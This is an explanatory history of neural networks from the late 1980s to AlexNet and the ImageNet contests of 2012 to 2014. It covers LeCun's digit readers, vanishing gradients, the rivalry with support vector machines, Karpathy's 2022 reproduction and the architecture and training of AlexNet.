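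Plaut and Hinton (1987), in *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, trained a network on an artificial task that resembled a problem in speech recognition. The input gave the energy of a sound in six frequency bands at nine moments, with random noise added, and the network had to decide whether the tone stayed level or rose at the beginning. It had 54 inputs, 24 hidden units and two outputs. When trained on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, it learned accidental patterns in the noise and did poorly on new examples. Plaut and Hinton then generated a new example every time, 250,000 in all, and the network got 97.8% right. They thought this was close to the best possible, because noise sometimes makes a rising tone look level. Real speech examples can't be generated without limit in this way, because people have to record and label them.

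Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories worked with real data from the start. The group used 9,298 handwritten digits from ZIP codes on mail passing through Buffalo, New York. A network with 9,760 weights learned from 7,291 of these 16-by-16-pixel images and misread 5% of the other 2,007. Training took three days on a Sun workstation.

*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, by LeCun, Boser and colleagues, described an improved version. It was a convolutional network, a design that saves weights by having many units share them. Each unit in the first hidden layer received input from a patch of only 5 by 5 pixels. The layer had four groups of 576 units, and all the units in a group used the same 25 weights and the same bias, so each group detected one small feature, such as an edge at a certain angle, anywhere in the image. The layer therefore needed only 104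 adjustable numbers, instead of the 59,904 it would have needed if every unit had its own. The next layer averaged neighbouring results, which made the network less sensitive to the exact position of a feature, and two more layers repeated these two steps. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 different weights. Having fewer weights made it less likely to memorise its small training set.

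The group added some printed digits to the data, and the new network misread 3.4% of the enlarged test set. All its errors were on handwritten digits, so it misread about 4.6% of those. Two people who tried the handwritten test images got about 2.5% wrong. A post office can pass doubtful cases to a human sorter, and Le Cun and his co-authors calculated that the network would have to reject 9% of the handwritten digits to bring its errors down to 1%. They set the cut-off using the test images, which may have made the result look a little better than it was. But about half of the errors came from an earlier step that had separated the digits badly, and another quarter came from wrong labels.

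Successors of this network, known as LeNet, became a commercial product. The 1998 version, LeNet-5, had about 60,000 weights. From 1996, banks used machines containing a LeNet to read the amounts on cheques. By 2001, these machines read an estimated 20 million cheques a day, about a tenth of all cheques in the United States. Hand-designed software still did part of the work, such as finding the amount on the cheque.

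### Why the early layers learned slowly

Backpropagation has a weakness that grows with the number of layers. In a simple chain of logistic units, each step backwards multiplies the error signal by a weight and by the slope of the curve, which is never more than 0.25. With weights of 1, ten layers multiply the signal by at most

0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

so the signal that reaches the first layer is about a million times weaker than the one that started at the output. If every unit's output is 0.9, the slope is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and the signal shrinks almost 30 billion times. The last layers then learn while the first ones hardly change from their random starting values. Raising the learning rate doesn't solve this, because a rate high enough for the first layer would throw the last layer about wildly.

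Larger weights can offset the shrinking, but they can also make the signal grow too large. With weights of 8 and the largest possible slope, each layer doubles the signal, so ten layers multiply it by about 1,000. Large weights also tend to push outputs close to 0 or 1, where the curve is nearly flat. In a real network, many paths contribute to each slope, so the change per layer is less regular, but the signal still tends to shrink or grow exponentially with depth.

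Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's in Munich, analysed this problem in his 1991 diploma thesis, written in German. In 1994 Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published a similar analysis of recurrent networks, which feed their own outputs back in at the next step. Training such a network on a sequence of 100 steps is like training one with 100 layers. Bengio and his colleagues showed that the conditions that let a recurrent network store information reliably also make its gradient vanish. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published a remedy called long short-term memory. It gives the network memory cells whose contents pass from one step to the next with a multiplier of 1, so the error signal neither shrinks nor grows along that route. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, dates many of the ideas behind the later revolution to a period of less than 12 months at the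 Munich laboratory in 1990 and 1991. He may overstate his own laboratory's role, but researchers did produce many ideas in the 1990s.

Plaut and Hinton had already found that depth slowed learning. On a small memory task, a network with one hidden layer needed 100 sweeps through the data, one with two needed 160, and one with four needed 373. Width seemed to slow learning too. On a slightly larger task, going from 10 hidden units to 100 raised the average number of sweeps from 212 to 531. But this slowdown came from a poorly chosen learning rate rather than a limit of the method. When they reduced the rate for connections into units with many inputs, the wide network needed only 121 sweeps.

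Vanishing gradients therefore can't explain the whole delay. They were a severe obstacle for recurrent networks and would have been one for networks of 50 layers. But LeCun's postcode reader had four hidden layers and learned its task in 30 passes, and AlexNet later had only eight layers of weights.

### Small datasets and slow machines

Sejnowski and Rosenberg wrote that they gave NETtalk a seven-letter window partly because their computing resources limited them to small networks. A simulation with 10,000 weights could process about two letters a second during training. When they tried an 11-letter window, accuracy on the common words rose from 95% to 97.5%.

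Slow machines also limit how many ideas a researcher can test. If a training run takes three days, a group with one workstation can try about ten settings a month, and neural networks have many settings. Groups had to write their own software too. LeCun and Léon Bottou built a neural-network simulator in the programming language Lisp, years before free programs could work out the backward pass automatically. LeCun (2019) observes in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software tools have greatly influenced progress in the field.

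The standard labelled datasets were small. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers have used since the 1990s, has 60,000 training images, and for a long time that counted as large. A network with millions of weights could memorise a dataset of that size.

### A rival with a guarantee

Support vector machines appeared in 1992. One of their inventors was Bernhard Boser, a co-author of the postcode paper. A support vector machine separates two classes with the flat boundary that lies farthest from the nearest examples on either side. If no flat boundary can separate the classes, the method in effect moves the data into a space with many more dimensions, where one can.

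This training problem appealed to researchers mainly because it is convex, which means that its error landscape has a single valley. The program always reaches the bottom, so two people with the same data and settings get the same answer. A neural network may end up in a different valley each time it is trained, with no proof that the valley is a good one.

Support vector machines were also accurate. In a 1998 comparison by LeCun's own group, LeNet-5 and the best support vector machine both misread 0.8% of the MNIST test digits when both were also trained on distorted copies of the training images. Most researchers had no reason to spend days adjusting a network that might do no better. A computer-vision researcher interviewed for *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) said that only five laboratories in the world knew how to make neural networks work.

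The rival method scaled poorly to large datasets, because the number of calculations grew much faster than the number of examples. This mattered little in the 1990s, when few people had a million labelled examples.

### Rejection and return

The sociologists Cardon, Cointet and Mazières studied how the field turned away from neural networks and back again. They write that neural networks had little institutional support from 1995 to 2007, and that conferences rejected papers about them. A small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on them, with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. The same computer-vision researcher recalled that when LeCun was a guest professor at his laboratory, nobody wanted to eat with him. LeCun would tell the researchers there that his ten-layer network did as well as the fashionable methods, and they would ask what was new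 about it.

Reviewers' standard objection was that neural networks "aren't convex". In 2007, NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected the group's papers, so the group held its own meeting in a Vancouver hotel and drove participants there. LeCun gave a talk titled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?" He presented results in which neural networks beat support vector machines and argued that colleagues cared too much about mathematical guarantees. He later said that if a method works in practice without a proof, the theory is at fault. Cardon and colleagues see this as a dispute about what counts as evidence. Supporters of neural networks wanted to judge methods by how well they predicted real, messy data, while their opponents wanted to know why a method worked.

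The field had been through something similar after Minsky and Papert's book. Olazaran (1996) examines that decline in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*. According to the official history, the book had shown that neural networks were a dead end. The evidence at the time allowed more than one interpretation, and Olazaran argues that this one took hold because of the rise of symbolic AI, the attempt to build intelligence from explicit rules and logic, which had its own funding and authorities. Cardon and colleagues report that a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research funds that two American military sponsors, ARPA and the Air Force, granted between 1964 and 1974.

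Olazaran also notes that the official history changed after neural networks revived in the late 1980s, and stories about the second decline call for similar caution. Cardon and colleagues rely on three anonymous interviews with French researchers who took part in the comeback, and people who turned out to be right have an incentive to remember their critics as foolish. It was reasonable for reviewers in 2000 to ask why they should prefer a slow, unreliable method that was no more accurate.

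The sociologists counted citations to about 106,000 publications on neural networks and 66,000 on symbolic AI, and found that neural networks pulled clearly ahead in the mid-1990s, just when the supposed winter began. This was probably because engineers and scientists in many fields used small neural networks as a routine tool, even as the leading conferences in machine learning and computer vision lost interest. Since students chose their topics and built careers around these few prestigious venues, the rejection there probably reduced the number of people working on deep networks by more than the citation counts suggest.

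### Pretraining, graphics chips and speech

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way of training a deep network one layer at a time. The first hidden layer learns, without labels, to capture the patterns in the input well enough to regenerate it. The program then freezes that layer, uses its outputs as the data for the next one, and repeats the process for each layer. Once every layer has sensible weights, training with labels adjusts the whole network together. The early layers no longer depend on a faint error signal from the distant output layer, and most of the learning can use unlabelled data, which is much easier to get.

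On MNIST, their network misread 1.25% of the test digits. The best comparable support vector machine misread 1.4%, and an ordinary network trained with backpropagation misread about 1.5%. None of the methods was given any information about how the pixels were arranged. The margin was small, but it gave researchers a reason to try deep networks again.

Pretraining later turned out to be mostly unnecessary. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio showed that much of the difficulty of training deep networks came from the choice of activation function and the size of the random starting weights, and that better choices made training far easier. The same year Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory used a GPU to train a large network with five hidden layers on distorted copies of the MNIST digits. They used plain backpropagation, with no pretraining or convolution, and the network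 misread only 0.35% of the test digits, a record at the time.

GPUs suit neural networks because each layer consists of thousands of independent multiplications, and a graphics chip can do many of them at once. Cardon and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Rajat Raina and others at Stanford, who used GPUs to train networks up to 70 times faster. At that rate, a ten-week job takes a day. The chips were already sold in large numbers for video games. Cireşan's group also used them to train DanNet, its 2011 contest winner.

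The largest practical gains before AlexNet came in speech recognition, which large companies had worked on for decades. Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton reported in 2009 that a deep network could beat the established methods at identifying speech sounds in a standard set of recordings. Microsoft researchers then tried the approach on telephone conversations, which are much harder. In 2011, a year before AlexNet, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu reported that a deep network with seven hidden layers had cut the share of wrongly transcribed words on one test from 27.4% to 18.5%, a reduction of about a third.

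### Rebuilding the 1989 network

The best evidence about which obstacle mattered most comes from a 2022 experiment. Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI at the carmaker Tesla, rebuilt LeCun's first postcode network 33 years after the original and retrained it on a laptop. Training took about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the three days it had taken on a Sun workstation. He did not use a GPU, because the network was too small to benefit from one without changes to the training procedure. With those changes, he expected a further speed-up of about 100 times.

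The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy took MNIST digits, shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels, and drew random sets of the same sizes as the originals. He also had to guess some details that the 1989 paper left out. His version misread 4.09% of the test digits, close enough to the original 5% to serve as a baseline. He then added newer techniques one at a time, without making the network larger.

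| Version | Training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Original result, 1989 | 7,291 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's reproduction | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| With a modern error formula | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| And a modern form of gradient descent | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| And random shifts of the images by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| And dropout, with a simpler curve in the units | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| Original techniques, more data | about 50,000 | 2.74% |
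| All the modern techniques, more data | about 50,000 | 1.25% |

Dropout means setting some of the values inside the network to zero at random during training, in this case a quarter of those entering the largest layer. This stops the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Dropout and the random shifts both reduce memorisation, and they produced most of the improvement. Together, the modern techniques cut the number of mistakes from 82 to 32, about 60%, but required nearly four times as much training. Karpathy also tried a tiny transformer of about the same size, but it did worse than the convolutional network. Using more data with the old techniques cut the error by a third.

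Taken at face value, these results suggest that the field mainly lacked technique, but slow computers held back the discovery of techniques as well as their use. Nothing in the table requires a modern computer to run, and someone who already knew the techniques could have got the error down to 1.59% on the Sun in about 12 days. Karpathy did already know which techniques would work, and could test each one in minutes. On the 1989 machine, the four successful changes would have taken nearly four weeks of computer time in total, and researchers at the time would have had to try many unsuccessful ones as well.

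A bigger collection of digits would also have been of limited use to LeCun's group in 1989. Karpathy made 100 passes through the larger training set, or five million presentations of an image, compared with about 168,000 in the original. That run would have taken about three months on the Sun.

Computers were far too slow for harder tasks. The Sun workstation carried out around 250,000 useful operations a second on LeCun's network. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would have taken the Sun about 60,000 years at that rate. No technique in Karpathy's table comes close to closing that gap, and he concluded that he too would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress in 1989.

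Computing power was therefore probably the main constraint for most of the period, with data close behind. Scepticism about neural networks mattered more towards the end. Programmable GPUs were available from 2007 and ImageNet from 2009, so a more enthusiastic field might have reached the results of 2012 a few years earlier, though hardly as early as 1995. The constraints also depended on the task. The computers of the 1990s were good enough for reading digits and cheques, and neural networks were already used for this.

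Karpathy also projected his findings another 33 years ahead, assuming the same lessons would hold. By his rough estimate, the large vision networks of 2022 had a million times as many weights as the 1989 network and were trained on 100 million times as much pixel data. He suggested that the networks of 2055 would look much the same in outline, but that both the networks and their datasets would be about 10 million times larger. A hobbyist would be able to train one of the best models of 2022 in about a minute on a personal device. Better techniques would roughly halve the error of the 2022 models on the same data, and much larger gains would need more computing power.

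The projection is based on one very small network, and another 33 years of growth at that pace would need a supply of chips and electricity that nobody can guarantee. Karpathy thought another trend was more important. He predicted that people would stop training networks for single tasks and by 2055 would ask one enormous network, in English, to do what they wanted.

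## AlexNet and the 2012 ImageNet contest

### Building ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li started the ImageNet project around the time she became a professor at Princeton in January 2007. As a doctoral student she had built Caltech 101, a set of about 9,000 photographs in 101 categories, and had noticed that vision programs did better when trained on larger and more varied collections. The vision scientist Irving Biederman had estimated that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object, and Li wanted photographs of nearly all of them. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, which draws on her memoir, a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far".

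Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a tree, with "whippet" on a branch below "dog". She dropped verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns such as "truth", which left about 22,000 categories. Her team then searched for pictures of each one on several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team also searched for phrases such as "whippet dog" and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

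Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to check the pictures. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, cut this to two years. Workers saw a definition and a batch of pictures, and picked out the pictures that matched. People disagree more about whether a picture shows a Burmese cat than about whether it shows a cat, so the team varied the number of votes by category. At least ten workers voted on a first sample from each category, and the team used these votes to estimate how far it could trust a given split. Workers then voted on each remaining picture until the result reached the required confidence.

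Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) reported in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that an independent group checked a sample of the categories labeled this way and found 99.7% of the labels correct. By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. It had a modest debut in 2009, when the conference that accepted Li's paper gave it a poster rather than a talk. Li started the contest partly to get people interested in ImageNet.

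### How the contest worked

The contest used a subset of ImageNet with 1,000 categories. In 2012 the teams received 1,281,167 labelled photographs for training and 50,000 more for checking their progress. They submitted labels for 100,000 test photographs whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. The main contest before ImageNet, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and about 20,000 images. It had a single category for dogs, whereas the 2012 ImageNet contest had separate categories for 120 breeds.

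Each photograph had only one official label, even if it showed several objects. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program had no way of knowing which of the two the label referred to. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched. In symbols,

top-5 error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

where N is the number of test images and dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for image i matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. An image therefore adds to the error only when all five guesses are wrong. Random guessing gives an error of 99.5%, a score that one entry in 2014 actually recorded.

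The organisers had also tried top-1 error, which allows only one guess, and a third measure that penalised mistaking a dog for a container ship more than confusing two breeds of dog. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so the organisers used only top-5 error from 2012 onwards.

### Hand-designed features

The best programs of 2010 and 2011 first described each image with features that researchers had designed by hand, rather than learning directly from pixels. The best-known of these features was SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform). SIFT divides a small patch of the image into a 4-by-4 grid of cells and records how strongly the brightness in each cell changes in each of eight directions. The resulting 128 numbers stay much the same if the light changes or the camera moves a little.

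A photograph yielded thousands of such descriptions, which the program had to condense into one list of fixed length. A common method was the Fisher vector, which records how the descriptions from an image differ from those of a typical image. A support vector machine then learned to tell the categories apart, the only step that used the labels. Researchers had worked out the earlier steps over years, and they usually improved the program by designing a better feature or a better way of summarising features.

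A team led by NEC Labs America won in 2010 with an error of 28.2%, and Xerox Research Centre Europe won in 2011 with 25.8%. The number of teams fell from eleven to four. Li later wrote that she had started to wonder whether ImageNet was a bet she had lost.

Meanwhile Hinton had asked Jitendra Malik, a prominent computer-vision researcher and a sceptic about neural networks, what it would take to convince people like him. Malik said it would take results on realistic photographs and suggested the PASCAL VOC dataset. Hinton thought it was too small, so Malik suggested ImageNet. In Toronto, Hinton's student Ilya Sutskever already believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data. In 2011 he persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky was unusually good at making code run fast on GPUs and had already written cuda-convnet, a program that trained convolutional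 networks on small images.

### Eight layers and 60 million weights

AlexNet needed inputs of a fixed size. The program shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 256 pixels long, cut out the central square, and gave the network a 224 by 224 pixel patch of it. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input was 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The only other preparation Krizhevsky and colleagues did was to subtract the average value of each pixel over the training set, so the network had to learn everything that hand-designed methods such as SIFT had supplied.

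The first five layers are convolutional, which means they apply filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the program slides across the image. At each position, the program multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the results. For example, a 3-by-3 filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The total is 0 on a patch of even brightness and 3 on a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, so this filter detects vertical edges.

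AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, and moves them four pixels at a time. The number of weights is

11 × 11 × 3 × 96 = 34,848

The filters fit in 55 by 55 positions, so the layer has 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 units. (Fitting 55 positions in a row takes 227 pixels, so the program presumably ran slightly past the edge of the patch.) If each unit had its own weight for every input, this layer alone would need almost 44 billion weights.

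After the last convolutional layer, 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers remain. The last three layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit has a separate weight for every number coming in. The first of them has 4,096 units and therefore

9,216 × 4,096 = 37,748,736

weights, over a thousand times as many as the first convolutional layer. The sizes in the final paper give the following counts for the whole network, without biases:

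| Layer | Filters or units | Weights | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 34,848 | 105 million |
| Convolutional 2 | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 307,200 | 224 million |
| Convolutional 3 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 884,736 | 150 million |
| Convolutional 4 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 663,552 | 112 million |
| Convolutional 5 | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 442,368 | 75 million |
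| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 units | 37,748,736 | 38 million |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 units | 16,777,216 | 17 million |
| Output | 1,000 units | 4,096,000 | 4 million |
| **Total** | | **60,954,656** | **about 724 million** |

The convolutional layers hold only 4% of the weights but do 92% of the multiplications, because they use each weight at many positions. The fully connected layers account for the rest. Despite their small share of the weights, the convolutional layers matter a great deal for accuracy. When the team removed any one of the middle convolutional layers, the top-1 error rose by about two percentage points.

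Pooling follows the first, second and fifth layers. It takes the largest value in each 3-by-3 window of neighbouring outputs and moves the window two steps at a time, which roughly halves the width and height of the grid. It serves the same purpose as the averaging in LeCun's postcode reader.

The 1,000 outputs go through a formula called softmax, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

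pₖ = e^(xₖ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

Here xₖ is the total for category k. The error for one photograph is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct category. The error is 0.69 if p is 50% and 4.6 if p is 1%.

The learned filters in the first layer were mostly edge detectors at various angles and sizes, along with blobs of colour. In the last hidden layer, photographs of the same kind of thing, such as elephants in different poses, produced similar lists of 4,096 numbers even when their pixels had little in common.

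### Training a network of this size

Krizhevsky's team listed four features of the design in order of importance and put the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, first. It replaces the S-shaped curve in each unit with

f(x) = max(0, x)

A ReLU turns a negative total into 0 and passes a positive one through unchanged. Its slope is 1 for any positive total, so it does not shrink the error signal passing back through the layers, whereas the logistic curve shrinks it by a factor of at least four at each layer. In a test on small images, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25% six times faster than one with tanh units, which use an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The team wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older curves.

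A ReLU's slope is 0 when its total is negative, so a unit whose total is negative for every image learns nothing. The team therefore set the initial biases in several layers to 1, which gave most units positive totals at the start of training.

The second problem was memory. Each card had only 3 gigabytes, as they were Nvidia GTX 580s, made for video games and sold for about $500. Krizhevsky split the filters evenly between two cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers. The filters in the third layer, for example, receive input from both halves of the second, but those in the fourth receive input only from their own card. Oddly, this split led the first-layer filters on one card to specialise in colour in every run, while those on the other were mostly insensitive to it.

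The third problem was overfitting, or memorising the training images. Even 1.2 million photographs were too few for 60 million weights. The program therefore trained on random patches of 224 by 224 pixels from the 256 by 256 squares, and on their mirror images. This multiplied the number of possible training images by 2,048, although most were nearly identical. The program also shifted the colours of each image at random, along the directions in which colours vary most across ImageNet, because an object remains the same object when the light changes. The computer's ordinary processor prepared these images while the GPUs worked on the previous batch, so the preparation took no extra time.

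The team also used dropout, the random zeroing that Karpathy later added to LeCun's network. They applied it to the first two fully connected layers, which held most of the weights, so that each unit there had a 50% chance of outputting 0 for any given training image. At test time they kept all the units active and halved their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

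The remaining design features were smaller. Local response normalisation divided each output by a number that grew with the outputs of neighbouring filters at the same position, so a strong response from one filter reduced those of its neighbours. Overlapping pooling used windows three units wide, spaced two units apart, whereas earlier networks had placed the windows side by side. At test time, the program averaged the network's predictions for ten patches of each photograph (the four corners, the centre and their mirror images).

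The paper gives these measurements, in percentage points of error:

| Feature | Top-1 gain | Top-5 gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs, with twice as many filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Local response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Random colour shifts | over 1 | not given |
| Averaging ten patches at test time | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| ReLUs | speed only | speed only |
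| Random patches and mirror images | not given | not given |
| Dropout | not given | not given |

The gain in the first row came from using a bigger network, since splitting the same network over two cards would not by itself make it more accurate. The missing figures for dropout and the random patches would have been useful, because the team wrote that the network overfitted substantially without dropout and that they would have had to use much smaller networks without the patches.

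The top-5 gains from the four refinements add up to 4.0 points. On the 2010 test images, AlexNet's top-5 error was 17.0%, against 25.7% for the best published rival. The refinements' combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate gains, but AlexNet would probably have won without any of them. Most of its advantage must have come from training a large convolutional network on a large dataset, and from whatever made that possible.

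The learning procedure itself had changed little since 1986. With the symbols used earlier for momentum, each weight changed by

Δw(t) = −ε ∂E/∂w(t) + 0.9 Δw(t−1) − 0.0005 ε w(t)

The first two terms are the rule in Rumelhart's letter. The third, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The program averaged the slopes over a batch of 128 images before each update, so one pass through the photographs gave about 10,000 updates. Krizhevsky divided the learning rate by ten whenever the error on the checking images stopped falling, which happened three times.

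Training took five to six days, during which the network went through the training images 90 times. The forward pass for each image took 724 million multiplications and as many additions, and the backward pass took roughly twice that, which brings the total to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Krizhevsky trained the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Hsu writes that Krizhevsky kept adjusting the settings and retraining the network for about a year. Hinton summed up their roles by saying that Sutskever thought they should do it, "Alex made it work, and I got the Nobel Prize".

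### The results

The team entered the 2012 contest as SuperVision, and the name AlexNet came later. The team's best entry averaged the predictions of seven networks. Two of these had an extra convolutional layer and had first trained on all of ImageNet, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories.

| Entry | Training data | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| One network | Contest images | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks | Contest images | 16.4% |
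| One network with an extra layer | All of ImageNet, then contest images | 16.6% |
| Average of seven networks | Both of the above | **15.3%** |
| Runner-up, University of Tokyo | Contest images | 26.2% |

The 15.3% figure is better known, but 16.4% is the fairer comparison with the runner-up because that entry used only the contest's own images. The gap is still 9.8 points, or nearly 10,000 of the 100,000 test photographs. Chance can't explain a gap that large, since Russakovsky and her co-authors calculated 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0% to 16.8% for the five networks and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, and a single AlexNet still beat that combination of hand-designed systems by eight points.

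SuperVision also won the contest's other main task, which was to draw a box around the object as well as name it. Its error was 34.2% when trained only on the contest's own images, against 50.0% for the University of Oxford in second place. On a much harder version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, AlexNet's top-5 error was 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best previously published result.

The abstract by Krizhevsky and colleagues on the conference's website still gives older error rates for the 2010 test images, 39.7% (top-1) and 18.9% (top-5). The rates in the final paper are 37.5% and 17.0%.

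The runner-up's error rate of 26.2% was slightly worse than the winning score of 2011. Xerox, the 2011 winner, entered again in 2012 with partners from the French institute INRIA and also did worse, with 27.1%. Hand-designed features may have reached a plateau, but the organisers had also replaced 90 of the categories with dog breeds, which are hard to tell apart. The yearly scores are therefore not perfectly comparable, which makes it harder to judge whether AlexNet broke the trend.

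Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that all their experiments suggested the results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

### What was new

Few of AlexNet's components were new. Backpropagation and convolutional networks were decades old, and Understanding AI notes that the design was similar to LeCun's networks of the 1990s but far larger. LeNet-5 had seven layers to AlexNet's eight, but a thousandth as many weights. Vinod Nair and Hinton had described ReLUs in 2010, and researchers had used shifted and distorted training images for years. Dropout was recent, but Hinton's group had published it separately a few months earlier. The team's own additions were mostly the two-GPU design, the normalisation, the overlapping pooling and very fast code.

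Convolutional networks had also run on GPUs before AlexNet. Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues trained one in 2006, about four times faster than on an ordinary processor. The closest forerunner was DanNet, which Dan Cireșan and others built in Schmidhuber's laboratory and which ran about 60 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireșan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported the best published results on three standard tests. The network misread 0.35% of the MNIST digits, misidentified 2.53% of the toys in the NORB set, and misclassified 19.51% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories.

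Schmidhuber has pressed DanNet's claims ever since. In SwissCognitive's *Interview with Jurgen Schmidhuber* (2021), he dates it to 1 February 2011 and calls it a practical breakthrough, much deeper and faster than the GPU networks of 2006. On a page titled *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images*, he lists its four contest wins:

- **May 2011:** Chinese handwriting
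- **August 2011:** traffic signs
- **March 2012:** dividing images into their parts (segmentation)
- **September 2012:** finding dividing cells in large images of breast tissue

He notes that all of them came before "the similar AlexNet" won anything. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), his earlier statement of priority, reports that his laboratory's deep networks had won eight contests in total by 2012, and describes the 2011 results as the world's first superhuman visual pattern recognition.

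The dates support him on the main point. A deep convolutional network trained on GPUs was beating its rivals in open contests more than a year before AlexNet. Krizhevsky's team cited the 2011 work and described their two-GPU design as "somewhat similar" to one of Cireșan's networks, whose columns, unlike AlexNet's, worked independently.

The "superhuman" claim is correct for the traffic-sign contest, where the network got 0.56% wrong and human volunteers averaged 1.16%. But traffic signs are designed to be easy to tell apart, and the contest had only 43 kinds, so the task was much narrower than naming any of 1,000 things in photographs from the web.

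DanNet's contests also involved smaller datasets, and most computer-vision researchers regarded MNIST and CIFAR-10 as toy problems. AlexNet's input images had 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's 32-by-32 pictures, and it had about 25 times as many training images. DanNet therefore hadn't shown that the approach would work on the kind of photographs researchers cared about. AlexNet showed that it did, and deserves credit for that. But since Cireșan's group had most of the same parts, and GPUs and ImageNet were available to anyone, another group would probably have got a similar result within a few years.

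### Florence and the next two years

The organisers announced the results in October 2012 at a computer-vision conference in Florence. Li had planned to stay home in California with her baby, but she flew over when she saw the scores. She recalled that most people in her field had thought of the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". That same year, according to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

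Krizhevsky presented the network to a packed room. LeCun stood up afterwards and called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Many veterans were not convinced. Malik, who was there, recalled that the results impressed everyone but that people argued about how far they would generalise. Sceptics asked whether the method would work for finding objects as well as for labelling whole images, and whether other groups could reproduce it or it depended on one student's skill with the settings. They also asked what guaranteed a good result next time, since gradient descent could get stuck in a local minimum.

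These were sensible questions about a single result, and they had answers within about two years because anyone could enter the contest and the team had published its GPU code.

| Year | Teams | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | NEC and partners | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 4 | Xerox | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 6 | University of Toronto | Convolutional networks | 16.4% |
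| 2013 | 24 | Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 36 | Google | Convolutional network, deeper | 6.7% |

(The team counts cover all the tasks in each year's contest. The errors are for entries that used only the contest's own training images.)

The vast majority of the 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks, and at least nine teams beat Toronto's 2012 error rate of 16.4%. One of those teams was a consultancy with a single named contributor. The University of Amsterdam cut its error rate from 29.6% in 2012 to 14.3% in 2013, and Oxford went from 27.0% to 15.2%. These results are better evidence than AlexNet's victory that the method didn't depend on a particular person. Ross Girshick and others soon adapted AlexNet to find objects in the PASCAL VOC photographs, where it beat the established methods. People stopped worrying about bad local minima because gradient descent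 kept working, though nobody had proved that it would avoid them.

By 2014 almost every team used convolutional networks. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote in the reprint that the field had switched "over the next year or two". According to Hsu, almost none of the leading computer-vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards.

These later results only partly support the prediction about faster GPUs and bigger datasets. The contest's training images did not change between 2012 and 2014, yet the error fell from 16.4% to 6.7%, so more data can't explain the improvement on this measure. Researchers built deeper networks instead of simply waiting for faster hardware. Oxford's 2014 entry had up to 19 layers of weights, and Google's team found a design that added depth and width without much extra computation. The reprint credits better hardware, more layers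 and "a host of technical advances" for the further threefold fall in error by 2015.

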